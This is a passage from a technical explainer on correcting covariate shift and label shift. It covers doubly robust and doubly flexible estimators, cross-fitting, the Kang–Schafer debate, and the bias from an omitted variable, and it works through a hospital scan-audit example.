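In the hospital audit, the correct weights are 0.4 for standard scanners and 1.6 for portable ones, and the correct outcome model predicts error rates of 14% and 36%. The table shows what happens when the auditors get the weights, the outcome model, or both wrong.

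| Weights (standard, portable) | Predicted error rates (standard, portable) | Average prediction at Q | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 14%, 36% | 31.6% | 0 | 31.6% |
| 0.4, 1.6 | 25%, 25% | 25% | +6.6 points | 31.6% |
| 1, 1 | 25%, 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.7, 1.3 | 19.5%, 30.5% | 28.3% | +1.65 points | 29.95% |

In the second row, the model's predictions are 11 points too high for standard scanners and 11 points too low for portable ones. The weighted average miss (actual minus predicted) is 0.5 × 0.4 × (−11) + 0.5 × 1.6 × 11 = 6.6 points, exactly the amount by which the average prediction is too low. In the third row, neither model accounts for scanner type, and the estimate is no better than the unweighted audit.

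The last row is closer to ordinary practice, since both models are partly right. Each is halfway between an uninformative model and the correct one, and each on its own would give 28.3%, which is 3.3 points too low. Together they give an estimate that is 1.65 points too low, so halving both errors has cut the bias to a quarter of the original 6.6 points.

The product form also means that an error in w adds no bias at inputs where g is right. But the two models tend to be wrong at the same inputs, because where the source has few cases, the analyst has little data for estimating either the density ratio or the average outcome.

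A correct outcome model protects against bias from bad weights, but needlessly large weights still raise the variance of the estimate, as they do in plain weighting. Lyu and Liu propose adjusting the weights to reduce this variance. If the original weights are correct, the adjustment shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the estimator stays doubly robust.

### Cross-fitting and slowly converging models

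Analysts often fit w and g with flexible machine learning methods. The estimator can then fail to correct errors in g if the residuals come from the same cases used to fit it. For example, if g is a neural network that has memorised its training labels, every residual on those cases is zero. The correction is therefore zero too, and the accuracy of the estimate depends entirely on how well the network predicts at new inputs.

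Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst splits the data at random into two halves, fits w and g on the first half, and computes the predictions, residuals and weights on the second. The analyst then swaps the halves and combines the two results, so every case contributes but no model is applied to the cases used to fit it. Kato and colleagues take the technique from double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018. Without cross-fitting, the standard proofs require a limit on the complexity of the fitted models, which modern machine learning methods often exceed.

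With cross-fitting, a doubly robust estimate can have root-n accuracy even when both of its models converge slowly. Root-n accuracy means that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as the error of an ordinary average does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the root-mean-square error of w multiplied by that of g. If both errors shrink like $n^{-0.3}$, the bias is at most $n^{-0.6}$, up to constants, which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

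| n | Error of w or g alone | Product of the two errors | Random error of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.0040 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 0.001 |

An analyst who relied on w alone could face a bias about six times the random error with 10,000 cases and 16 times with a million. Over the same range, the bias of the doubly robust estimate falls from 40% of the random error to 25%, and this ratio keeps falling with more cases. Confidence intervals that ignore the doubly robust estimate's bias therefore become accurate as the sample grows.

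Kato and colleagues require the product of the two errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where n is again the smaller of the two sample sizes. This holds if both models' errors shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, or if one shrinks more slowly and the other fast enough to compensate. The errors of the kernel-based ratio estimates described earlier always shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so the outcome model's error only needs to shrink at the rate $n^{-1/4}$.

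### Training a regression

The same construction can supply a training loss. Let f be the regression that the analyst wants to train for the target. Kato and colleagues choose the f that minimises

$$E_Q[(g - f)^2] + E_P\big[\,w\,\{(Y - f)^2 - (g - f)^2\}\,\big].$$

The first term uses the outcome model g's predictions in place of the missing target outcomes. The second uses observed source outcomes to correct for the difference between predictions and outcomes. When g is right, the second term equals the weighted variance of Y given X, which does not depend on f, so wrong weights cannot change which f has the lowest estimated error. The whole expression equals f's squared error on the target when the weights w are right, whatever g is.

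Even when g is available, training f is useful to an analyst who can use a flexible model along the way but needs a simple final model, perhaps because other people have to interpret it.

Kato and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 source cases and the inputs of 500 target cases. They drew each case's two inputs from normal distributions whose means differed between source and target, and made the outcome a quadratic function of the inputs plus noise with variance 1. The final model was either linear, which is the wrong form, or quadratic, which is the right one. For g they used kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves. The table gives the mean squared errors when the two inputs were independent.

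| Training method | Linear model (wrong form) | Quadratic model (right form) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 7.295 | 1.008 |
| Weighted | 3.820 | 1.022 |
| Doubly robust | 3.085 | 1.078 |
| Fitted to the predictions of g | 3.062 | 1.009 |

When the model had the wrong form, weighting removed nearly half of the error, and the doubly robust method removed more. When the model had the right form, unweighted training was already close to the minimum possible error of 1, and the doubly robust method did slightly worse. The doubly robust method performed less well with a yes-or-no outcome, reducing the error only from 0.194 to 0.189 when the model had the wrong form and raising it from 0.154 to 0.198 when the model had the right form.

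The last row of the table shows that the improvement came from the flexible outcome model, g. Fitting the linear model to the predictions of g did as well as the full doubly robust method, and Kato and colleagues also credit g. When they replaced g with the simple model itself, the method did worse than both unweighted and weighted training. Cross-fitting made little difference to the doubly robust linear model, which had an error of 3.067 without it.

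These simulations therefore provide little evidence about whether the method protects against a bad outcome model, because g was good, with an error of 1.025 when used directly for prediction. The proof of root-n accuracy also doesn't cover the case where the method helped, because it assumes that f has the right form and that the density ratio is bounded, and neither was true there.

Kato and colleagues' results describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. In November 2025, Lee and Ma published a bound for finite samples. With high probability, the fitted model's excess squared error on the target is at most

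$$4\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert\,\lVert g - g_0\rVert \;+\; \text{sampling terms},$$

where the double bars denote root-mean-square error over the source. The sampling terms depend on the two sample sizes, on the largest values that the estimated w and g can take, and on how flexible the class of candidate models is. For neural networks with bounded parameters, they shrink like one over the square root of the smaller sample size. The bound assumes that the class contains the true average of Y given X. It does not depend on how the analyst obtained w and g.

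The accuracy of w and g affects the bound only through the product of their errors. If those errors shrink like $n^{-\alpha}$ and $n^{-\beta}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-(\alpha+\beta)}$. For example, if the density ratio's error shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, the outcome model's error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/6}$ and the product will still shrink as fast as the sampling terms. The bound for plain weighting contains the error of w by itself, so that error has to shrink like about $n^{-1/2}$ to do as well.

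The bound is a better guide to the error's convergence rate than to its size. Suppose all outcomes and predictions lie between −1 and 1, the estimated weights can reach 10, and the analyst has 10,000 cases from each population. At 95% confidence, one of the bound's sampling terms alone is about 7.6, even though the squared error can never exceed 4.

Lee and Ma also state a faster bound, of order 1/n, for correct models with a fixed number of parameters, regardless of the quality of w and g. That cannot be true in general. Suppose Y equals x exactly, and x is either 0.5 or 1. The two values are equally common in the source, but x is 1 in 80% of the target. An analyst sets every weight to 1 and every prediction of g to 0, then uses the doubly robust loss to fit a line through the origin. The slope converges to $E_P[x^2]/E_Q[x^2] = 0.625/0.85$, or about 0.74, although the true slope is 1. Unweighted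 training would have found the right slope, so the doubly robust loss can make a model worse when both w and g are wrong.

### A different method with the same name

Reddi, Póczos and Smola (2015), in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, use the term "doubly robust" for a method without the residual correction. They first train a model on the unweighted source data, then train a second model on the weighted data with a penalty for moving away from the first. If the first model was already good, the second stays near it, and if not, the weighted data can pull it away.

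This method mainly addresses variance, and the product formula does not apply to it. Unweighted training uses the full sample, so it gives a stable starting point. Reddi and colleagues recommend the second step when the effective sample size is much smaller than the actual one. Their theory requires the best weighted model to be much closer to the best unweighted model than to zero, the default starting point.

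They tested the method on 20 standard datasets, drawing biased training samples whose effective size was less than a third of their actual size. Plain weighting had a higher average error than no weighting on seven of the datasets. The two-step method had a lower average error than plain weighting on 17 datasets and a lower average error than no weighting on 18. On the other two, it was 3% worse than no weighting, which was within the variation between trials.

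### Two slightly wrong models

Double robustness guarantees consistency only if at least one of the two models is correct, but most analysts have two models that are approximately right. Bang and Robins (2005), who recommended using these estimators routinely, argued that the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct. Kang and Schafer set out to test such a case and found that combining the two models can do far worse than using either alone.

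In their simulation, half of the people in a population do not report their outcome, and the analyst wants the average for everyone. Respondents are the source and the whole population is the target, so the density ratio is proportional to one over a person's probability of responding. Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of responding stands for 20 people. The true average is 210, but respondents average 200.

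Four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of responding. The analyst sees distorted versions of these variables and fits the usual linear regression for the outcome and logistic regression for the chance of responding. Both models are wrong but appear to fit well. In one sample that Kang and Schafer examined, the linear regression explained 81% of the variation in respondents' outcomes, and each wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. The table gives root-mean-square errors over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each.

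| Estimator | Both models right | Only weights right | Only outcome model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 1.81 | 1.81 | 12.10 | 12.10 |
| Regression | 1.17 | 1.72 | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Doubly robust | 1.17 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 157.21 |

The first three columns match the theory. With both models wrong, the doubly robust estimator's error was 157, about 16 times the 10-point error from averaging the respondents. More data increased the error, which was only 12.96 with samples of 200. A few samples with very large errors account for much of the 157, but they barely affect the median error, which was still 5.32, compared with 2.80 for weighting and 1.15 for regression.

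The cause is a few enormous weights. Each weight is the reciprocal of an estimated probability of responding, so where the true probability is near zero, a slight error in the estimate produces a huge error in the weight. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found a sample in which one respondent had an estimated probability below 1/17,000. In a sample of 1,000, the estimator multiplies that person's residual by more than 17, so a prediction that misses by 10 moves the estimated average by more than 170.

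Robins and colleagues accept that the standard estimator fails here, but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They point out that Robins and Wang had already warned in 2000 that regression may be preferable when the weights vary greatly. They also present "bounded" doubly robust estimators, whose estimates cannot fall outside the possible range of the outcome. One of these uses the weights to fit the outcome model by least squares. This makes the weighted residuals average exactly zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the average prediction. When they reran the simulation, bounded versions had root-mean-square errors between about 2.8 and 3.8, compared with 84 for the standard version and 1.7 for regression. The figure of 84 differs so much from Kang and Schafer's 157 because rare samples dominate the standard version's error, and 1,000 repetitions are too few to estimate it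 precisely.

Regression still did better, which Robins and colleagues attribute to luck or "cherry-picking" in the design of the example. They then swapped respondents and nonrespondents, so that the analyst had to estimate the average from the outcomes of the former nonrespondents. Regression then had more bias and a larger mean squared error than every doubly robust estimator they tried. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, also observe that one could just as well build an example in which regression does poorly. Regression has to extrapolate where responses are very unlikely, and in Kang and Schafer's example the extrapolation happens to do little harm.

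In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) deny choosing the example to favour regression. They had modelled it loosely on a study of dieting and body mass in adolescents, fixed its main features beforehand, and expected the doubly robust estimators to do better. They say they would not recommend regression for routine use either. In their account, regression succeeded because its errors, though large, nearly cancelled among the nonrespondents. The errors also followed a similar pattern among respondents and nonrespondents, which made them hard to correct with estimated weights.

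Robins and colleagues also show that ordinary linear regression is doubly robust in a limited sense. Least squares makes the source residuals average zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every input, so their weighted average is zero for any w that is a linear function of the inputs. If the true density ratio is linear, the average prediction over the target is therefore right even when the outcome is not linear in the inputs. Real density ratios are rarely linear, so this protection is unreliable.

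Tsiatis and Davidian suggest a hybrid that uses the outcome model alone where the estimated probability of responding is very small and the doubly robust formula elsewhere. Kang and Schafer like the idea, and also recommend plotting the outcome model's residuals against the estimated probabilities. In an example that another commentator, Tan, designed to make regression fail, this plot showed that the predictions went wrong exactly where responses were rare. Adding a flexible function of the estimated probability to the regression reduced its error to 1.27, about the same as that of Tan's own doubly robust estimators.

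These diagnostics work only if there are some cases in the sparse region. Robins and colleagues warn that when the weights vary greatly, analysts generally cannot tell from the data whether regression or a doubly robust estimator is closer to the truth. They advise analysts either to report how the answer changes under different models for w and g, or not to estimate the average at all.

### Right about the measured variables

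All these guarantees depend on the assumption of covariate shift given the measured X. The derivation of the product formula relies on this assumption to treat $E_Q[g_0]$ as the right answer, with $g_0$ learned from the source. Kang and Schafer call the corresponding assumption about missing data unrealistic in many applications.

A "right" outcome model therefore gives the correct source average for each value of X, and "right" weights are the correct density ratio for X. The hospital auditors can get both exactly right and still get the wrong error rate for hospital Q if portable scans there come from sicker patients and are harder to read. Both models would then omit the same variable, so neither could correct the other. Cross-fitting, a more flexible g or a larger audit would still give 31.6%.

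## How is label shift corrected, and how can an unmeasured variable spoil the correction?

The weight for label shift, $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$, depends on the outcome, which is unobserved in the target. Most methods therefore estimate $q(y)$ from a classifier's predictions on the target inputs.

### Black-box shift estimation

Suppose 10% of source patients have a disease, and a classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The classifier's confusion matrix gives the share of source patients with each combination of prediction and true condition.

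| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Not flagged | 2% | 81% | 83% |

In the target, the classifier flags 38% of patients. Its answer depends only on a patient's inputs, X. If sick patients have the same distribution of X in both populations, it must also flag 80% of the sick in the target, and by the same argument 10% of the healthy. With target prevalence π, the flag rate is therefore

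$$0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.38, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{0.38 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 40\%.$$

The weights are 0.4/0.1 = 4 for sick patients and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for healthy ones. In the source, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of unflagged patients are sick. Applying those rates to the target, as if covariate shift held, would give a prevalence of only 19.4%.

With more than two classes, there is one equation for each answer $\hat y$ that the classifier can give:

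$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y, y)\, w(y).$$

Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's predictions. They later learned that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. Besides label shift and overlap, the method needs an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier flags the sick and the healthy at different rates, so even a poor classifier works if the sample is large enough.

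In a small sample, a poor classifier makes the prevalence estimate much less precise. With 1,000 target patients, the flag rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 turns this into 2.2 points of prevalence. If the classifier flagged 35% of the sick and 25% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 14 points. The matrix is also estimated with error, and estimating the 80% from 100 sick source patients adds about as much uncertainty as the target sample does. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, warns that inverting the matrix can turn small fluctuations into large errors, especially for rare classes, and proposes a Bayesian version in which similar classes, such as cars and buses, share information.

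The analyst can retrain the classifier with the weights, though their effect may fade in a large network. Alternatively, the analyst can multiply the classifier's probabilities by the weights and rescale the results to sum to 1. For a flagged patient, this second method raises the probability of disease from 47% to 84%.

### Maximum likelihood and calibration

A yes-or-no flag discards information, since a patient with a score of 95% counts the same as one with a score of 55%. Saerens and colleagues proposed a maximum-likelihood method in 2002 that uses the probabilities themselves. It chooses the weights that maximise

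$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \sum_y f_y(\tilde x_j)\, w(y),$$

where $f_y(\tilde x_j)$ is the classifier's probability of class y for target case j, and the weights must average 1 over the source.

The usual algorithm starts from the source prevalence. It adjusts every target patient's probability to the current prevalence estimate, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats. If the classifier gives every flagged patient a probability of 47% and everyone else 2.4%, the estimate rises from 10% to 19.4%, 28.1% and 33.8%, and eventually settles at 40%. The first step gives the same estimate as assuming covariate shift, because it uses the source probabilities unchanged.

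The method depends on calibration, which means that among source patients with a predicted probability of 47%, 47% are sick. Neural networks are often overconfident. In the extreme case, a classifier would give every flagged patient a probability of 100% and everyone else 0%. The method would then return the flag rate, without correcting for the classifier's mistakes. Even on the source population, it would estimate a prevalence of 17% instead of 10%.

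Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that maximum likelihood converges to the right weights if the classifier is calibrated across all classes together and its confusion matrix, computed from its probabilities, is invertible. They also show that black-box shift estimation is roughly maximum likelihood with a crude form of calibration, in which the confusion matrix supplies one set of probabilities for each predicted class. They attribute its lower accuracy to the information this loses. In their experiments, maximum likelihood with finer calibration had between a tenth and a half of the mean squared error of black-box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. But they cite experiments by Alexandari and colleagues in which maximum likelihood did worse than black-box shift estimation until the network was recalibrated on held-out source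 data.

Some newer methods try to avoid this requirement. *Survival analysis under label shift* describes a 2023 estimator by Tian and colleagues that achieves root-n accuracy without calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) starts with the class shares among the classifier's most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction to the current shares and then updating the shares. Only the top label for each case matters, so the probabilities need not all be accurate. The method beat maximum likelihood on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it assumes that the classifier is already fairly accurate and is confident in most of its predictions.

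### Regularisation and confidence regions

When the confusion matrix is close to singular, the estimated weights can be very unstable. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2019) published a regularised version of black-box shift estimation that penalises weights far from 1. The penalty makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards no shift, so in the disease example the weight of 4 would be estimated too low. The method also gives a single set of weights without measuring their uncertainty.

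Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, instead find every set of weights compatible with the data. They put a confidence interval around each entry of the confusion matrix and each share of the classifier's answers in the target. Writing $\underline C, \overline C$ and $\underline q, \overline q$ for the lower and upper ends of these intervals, they keep the weights that satisfy

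$$\overline C\, w \ge \underline q, \qquad \underline C\, w \le \overline q, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest weights possible for each class under these constraints. The intervals are valid at any sample size if label shift holds.

In the disease example, if we sample 1,000 patients from each population and the sample proportions equal the true ones, the 95% confidence interval for the weight on sick patients runs from about 2.3 to 6.7. With 100,000 patients from each, it runs from about 3.8 to 4.2.

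An earlier method by Si and colleagues carries the same intervals through each step of solving the equations. It can use the low end of an entry's interval in one step and the high end in another, so the resulting intervals include weights that no single matrix could produce. Li and colleagues prove that their own intervals are never wider than those from Si and colleagues' method. In a simulation with 200 classes, the older intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide.

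### The doubly flexible estimator

If Y is continuous, such as a severity score, the weight is a whole curve instead of a short list of numbers, which makes it much harder to estimate. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, avoid estimating it. They look for a function b(X) whose average among cases with outcome y is exactly y:

$$E[\,b(X) \mid Y = y\,] = y \quad \text{for every } y.$$

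Under label shift, a function that satisfies this in the source also satisfies it in the target, so its average over the target inputs equals the average of Y there. In the disease example, Y is 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. Let $b_1$ be the value of b for a flagged patient and $b_0$ its value for anyone else. They must satisfy $0.8\,b_1 + 0.2\,b_0 = 1$ and $0.1\,b_1 + 0.9\,b_0 = 0$, so $b_1 = 9/7$ and $b_0 = -1/7$. The target average is then 0.38 × 9/7 − 0.62 × 1/7 = 40%. The values of b cannot be predicted probabilities of disease, since one is above 1 and the other is negative.

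The full estimator has the same shape as a doubly robust one:

$$\hat\mu = E_Q[\,b(X)\,] + E_P[\,w^*(Y)\,(Y - b(X))\,].$$

Here w* is a working guess at the weights. Among source cases with any given outcome, $Y - b(X)$ averages zero, so the second term is zero in the limit even if the guess is wrong. The analyst uses a working model of Y given X to choose among the functions that satisfy the condition. If this model is wrong, the estimate is less precise but not biased.

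Unlike a doubly robust estimator, the doubly flexible one allows both working models to be wrong, but it still assumes label shift and needs accurate averages given Y. The analyst estimates those averages from labelled source data by regressing on the single variable Y, which is much easier than modelling X in full. Solving for b is harder. For a yes-or-no outcome it amounts to inverting the confusion matrix, but for a continuous outcome it requires solving an integral equation in which small errors can have large effects.

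X must also distinguish the outcomes well enough for there to be only one solution. Lee and colleagues give an example with three outcomes and a two-valued X, where X is 0 for 1/5, 1/8 and 2/3 of cases with outcomes 0, 1 and 2, respectively. If X is 0 for 7/12 of target cases, the target could have 18% of cases at outcome 0, none at 1 and 82% at 2, or it could have none at 0, 15% at 1 and 85% at 2. The average outcome is 1.64 in the first case and 1.85 in the second, and no amount of data on X can show which is right.

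In simulations with about 250 cases from each population and a true average of 1, the doubly flexible estimator had a root-mean-square error of 0.13 when both working models were wrong. Weighting had an error of 0.26 with the same wrong weights and 0.23 even with the true ones. Lee and colleagues also applied the estimator to intensive care records from a Boston hospital, with an organ failure score as Y. The source was patients with private, other government or no insurance, and the target was patients on Medicaid or Medicare. The target's actual average was 3.74, compared with 3.76 from the doubly flexible estimator and 4.05 from weighting with the wrong working weights.

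Before doing this, Lee and colleagues checked the label shift assumption by testing whether, among patients with the same score, each of the 16 inputs had the same distribution in both groups. They found no sign of a violation. But the check used the target's outcomes, which an analyst who needed the estimator would not have, and testing inputs one at a time can miss changes in how the inputs vary together.

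### An unrecorded milder form

Suppose now that many of the target's sick patients have a milder form of the disease, which nobody recorded, and that the classifier flags only 60% of the target's sick. Prevalence is still 40%, so the flag rate is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 30%. The analyst, still assuming 80%, calculates

$$\hat\pi = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 28.6\%.$$

The weight on sick patients is 2.86 instead of 4. The form of the disease is an omitted variable, U. Label shift holds given disease and form together but fails given disease alone, because the mix of forms among the sick differs between the populations. The doubly flexible estimator also gives 28.6%, because its function b depends on the same 80% and 10%.

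The error also affects predictions for individual patients. After adjusting the classifier with these weights, the analyst would estimate an unflagged target patient's chance of disease at 8%, when the true figure is 23%.

If s and f are the source flag rates for the sick and the healthy, and $s_Q$ and $f_Q$ are the target rates, the estimate in large samples is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\pi\, s_Q + (1-\pi)\, f_Q - f}{s - f}.$$

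A change in the flag rate among the healthy distorts the prevalence estimate most when the disease is rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 1% and an unrecorded respiratory infection raises the flag rate among the healthy from 10% to 12%. The estimated prevalence is then 3.8%, nearly four times the true value.

Unlabelled target data may not reveal the problem. Label shift with a prevalence of 28.6% would also produce a flag rate of 30%, and the analyst has only one equation for one unknown, so the flag rate can't be used to check the label shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues' test for label shift compares the flag rates in the two populations. It would correctly detect a change from 17% to 30%, but an analyst using it would attribute the whole change to prevalence, because the test relies on the assumption that the distribution of X given Y is fixed.

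Richer inputs sometimes reveal the problem. If the milder form produced many middling scores that were rare among both the sick and the healthy in the source, no mixture of the two source groups would match the target's scores. But suppose that two in seven of the target's sick have silent infections and look exactly like healthy patients in every measured input. The classifier flags 10% of these and 80% of the other sick patients, so it again flags 60% of the sick overall. The target inputs then have the same distribution as those of a population with ordinary disease and 28.6% prevalence, so no test on unlabelled data can distinguish the two populations, however many measured inputs it uses.

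The silent cases make up 11.4% of target patients, and the estimated prevalence is 11.4 points too low. A small group of unusual cases would do less damage. Lecestre (2026) proves in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that when a few target cases resemble no source class, the extra error in the maximum-likelihood estimate is limited by how common those cases are, whatever they look like.

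Confidence regions account only for sampling error, so they do not solve the problem. With 1,000 patients from each population and a flag rate of 30%, Li and colleagues' method gives an interval for the weight of about 1.5 to 5.1, which contains the true value of 4. With 100,000 from each, the interval is about 2.7 to 3.0, which excludes the true value.

Li and colleagues observed this effect in a simulation with five classes. They used their regions to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time, and violated the label shift assumption by making each class 20% more variable in the target. The sets contained the true label 91.3% of the time with samples of 50 and 87.5% with samples of 100,000, close to the 87.2% with the true weights. Even the true weights gave less than 90% because they correct only for the change in how common each class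 is.

Real data can behave the same way. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of road users and objects in Singapore and tested it in Boston, where trailers were 26 times as common. Even with weights calculated from Boston's actual labels, the prediction sets contained the true label less than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think the label shift assumption probably fails here, which would happen if, for example, Boston's vehicles or street scenes look different from Singapore's.

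### When some features shift along with the label

Some models relax label shift by letting the distribution of a few measured features, Z, change along with that of Y. Sparse joint shift allows any change in the joint distribution of Z and Y, but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features given Z and Y stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* focuses on the case where the distribution of Y given Z changes, which it calls conditional probability shift. If only the distribution of Z changes, the probability of each class given all the features stays the same, so the classifier needs no correction.

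The paper gives an example with two age groups of equal size. In the source, 20% of people aged 40 or under and 40% of older people have a disease. In the target, the figures are 10% and 50%. Overall prevalence is 30% in both populations, so a method that assumes label shift makes no correction. But if the classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy at every age, a flagged younger patient's probability of disease falls from 67% in the source to 47% in the target.

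The correction applies the weights separately at each value of Z:

$$q(y \mid x, z) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x, z)\,\frac{q(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

With two age groups, the analyst can solve the flag-rate equation separately for each group. The target flag rates of 17% for younger patients and 45% for older ones give prevalences of 10% and 50%. When Z has many values, the conditional probability shift model uses a regression to describe how prevalence varies with Z, and fits that regression to the target data with a version of the maximum-likelihood algorithm. In experiments on synthetic data and hospital records, the model classified target cases more accurately than existing methods, particularly when overall prevalence had not changed.

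These models could correct the prevalence estimate in the disease example if age explained the milder form. Suppose that in both populations the classifier flags 90% of sick patients over 40 but 50% of younger ones. If 75% of the sick are over 40 in the source and 25% in the target, the share of sick patients flagged falls from 80% to 60%. An analyst who recorded age could correctly estimate prevalence within each age group.

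If the milder form came from vaccination and nobody recorded who was vaccinated, solving within age groups would not remove the bias. Vaccinated and unvaccinated patients of the same age would have different symptoms, so a change in the vaccination rate would bias the estimate for each age group just as it biased the overall one. The analyst would need vaccination records or another measurement with the same information.

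## How does an omitted variable bias the weights and the outcome model?

Suppose the auditors of the scan reader later record from the patients' notes at both hospitals whether each patient was severely ill. The omitted variable U is 1 for a severely ill patient and 0 for anyone else. The table splits the scans by scanner type and severity. The long weight w of each group is its share of the scans at Q divided by its share at P.

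| Scanner | Patient | Share at P | Share at Q | Error rate at both hospitals | Long weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mild | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Standard | Severe | 10% | 10% | 30% | 1 |
| Portable | Mild | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Portable | Severe | 20% | 60% | 60% | 3 |

The true error rate at Q is 0.1 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44%. The auditors' estimate from scanner type alone was 31.6%, which is 12.4 percentage points too low.

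Covariate shift holds given X and U together, because the model errs equally often on the same kind of scan and patient at both hospitals. It fails given X alone. Severely ill patients account for 40% of portable scans at P and 75% at Q, so the error rate on portable scans is 36% at P and 50% at Q. On standard scans it is 14% at P and 20% at Q. The weights on scanner type corrected for Q's larger number of portable scans, but not for the sicker patients within each type.

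The auditors could not have detected this from the original audit. They would have had exactly the same data if severe illness had been as common at Q as at P among patients scanned on the same type of machine, and 31.6% would then have been right.

### One hidden cause, several shifts

Reddy and colleagues use three causal graphs to show how a shift in the distribution of a hidden cause U can change the data. An arrow means that one variable affects another.

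| Graph | Example of U | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| U → Y → X | an outbreak that makes a disease more common | X given Y (label shift) |
| U → X → Y | a budget that affects errors only through the choice of scanner | Y given X (covariate shift) |
| U → X and U → Y | severity, which affects both the choice of scanner and the errors | X and Y given U |

In the third graph, a change in U alone can alter every distribution that the analyst might have hoped to hold fixed. Suppose we raise the share of severely ill patients at hospital P from 30% to 70% and leave everything else alone, including how often patients of each severity get a portable scan and how often the model errs on each kind of scan and patient.

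| | 30% severe | 70% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Portable share of scans (X) | 50% | 60% |
| Error rate (Y) | 25% | 39% |
| Error rate on portable scans (Y given X) | 36% | 51% |
| Portable share of the scans with errors (X given Y) | 72% | 78% |

The third row rules out covariate shift, and the fourth rules out label shift. The joint distribution of X and Y given U is still the same, but an analyst who hasn't measured U can't use this. Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden causes usually affect both X and Y, which would make the third graph the normal case.

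Hospital Q also uses portable machines more often than hospital P for patients of the same severity. Covariate shift given X and U allows this difference, since it restricts only the distribution of Y given X and U.

A hidden cause can reverse the apparent direction of a relationship. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments with different average values of U. Y rose with X within each environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

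### The bias formula

The short weight at each x is the average of the long weights there:

$$w_s(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_u \frac{q(x,u)}{p(x)} = \sum_u p(u \mid x)\,\frac{q(x,u)}{p(x,u)} = E_P[\,w \mid X = x\,].$$

For portable scans at P, 60% of which come from mildly ill patients, the average weight is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6, the same as in the original audit. The short outcome model is also an average, $g_s(x) = E_P[\,g(x,U) \mid X = x\,]$. For portable scans it is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 36%.

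The short weights are therefore right on average for each type of scanner, but wrong for particular patients. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, shows that their error depends on how much U still differs between the populations among cases with the same X. In the notation used here,

$$w(x,u) = w_s(x)\,\frac{q(u \mid x)}{p(u \mid x)}.$$

Severe illness is 75/40 = 1.875 times as common among portable scans at Q as at P, so each severe portable scan should count 1.6 × 1.875 = 3 times. Each mild portable scan should count 0.67 times. The auditors counted both kinds 1.6 times.

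Chernozhukov and colleagues derive the bias from these averaging properties. The true target average is $\theta = E_P[w\,g]$, and the short analysis gives $\theta_s = E_P[w_s\,g_s]$. Write w as $w_s + (w - w_s)$ and g as $g_s + (g - g_s)$, and multiply out:

$$\theta = E_P[w_s g_s] + E_P[w_s(g-g_s)] + E_P[(w-w_s)g_s] + E_P[(w-w_s)(g-g_s)].$$

The first term is $\theta_s$. In the second, $w_s$ is constant at any given x while $g - g_s$ averages zero there, so the term vanishes. The third vanishes for the same reason, with the roles of the weight and the outcome model swapped. This leaves

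$$\theta - \theta_s = E_P[\,(g - g_s)(w - w_s)\,].$$

In the hospital example, each group of scans contributes the following amounts.

| Scanner | Patient | g − g_s (points) | w − w_s | Share at P | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mild | −4 | −0.15 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Standard | Severe | +16 | +0.60 | 10% | 0.96 |
| Portable | Mild | −16 | −0.93 | 30% | 4.48 |
| Portable | Severe | +24 | +1.40 | 20% | 6.72 |

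The contributions add up to 12.4 points. All four are positive because the auditors underestimated the model's error rate on the same groups that they underweighted.

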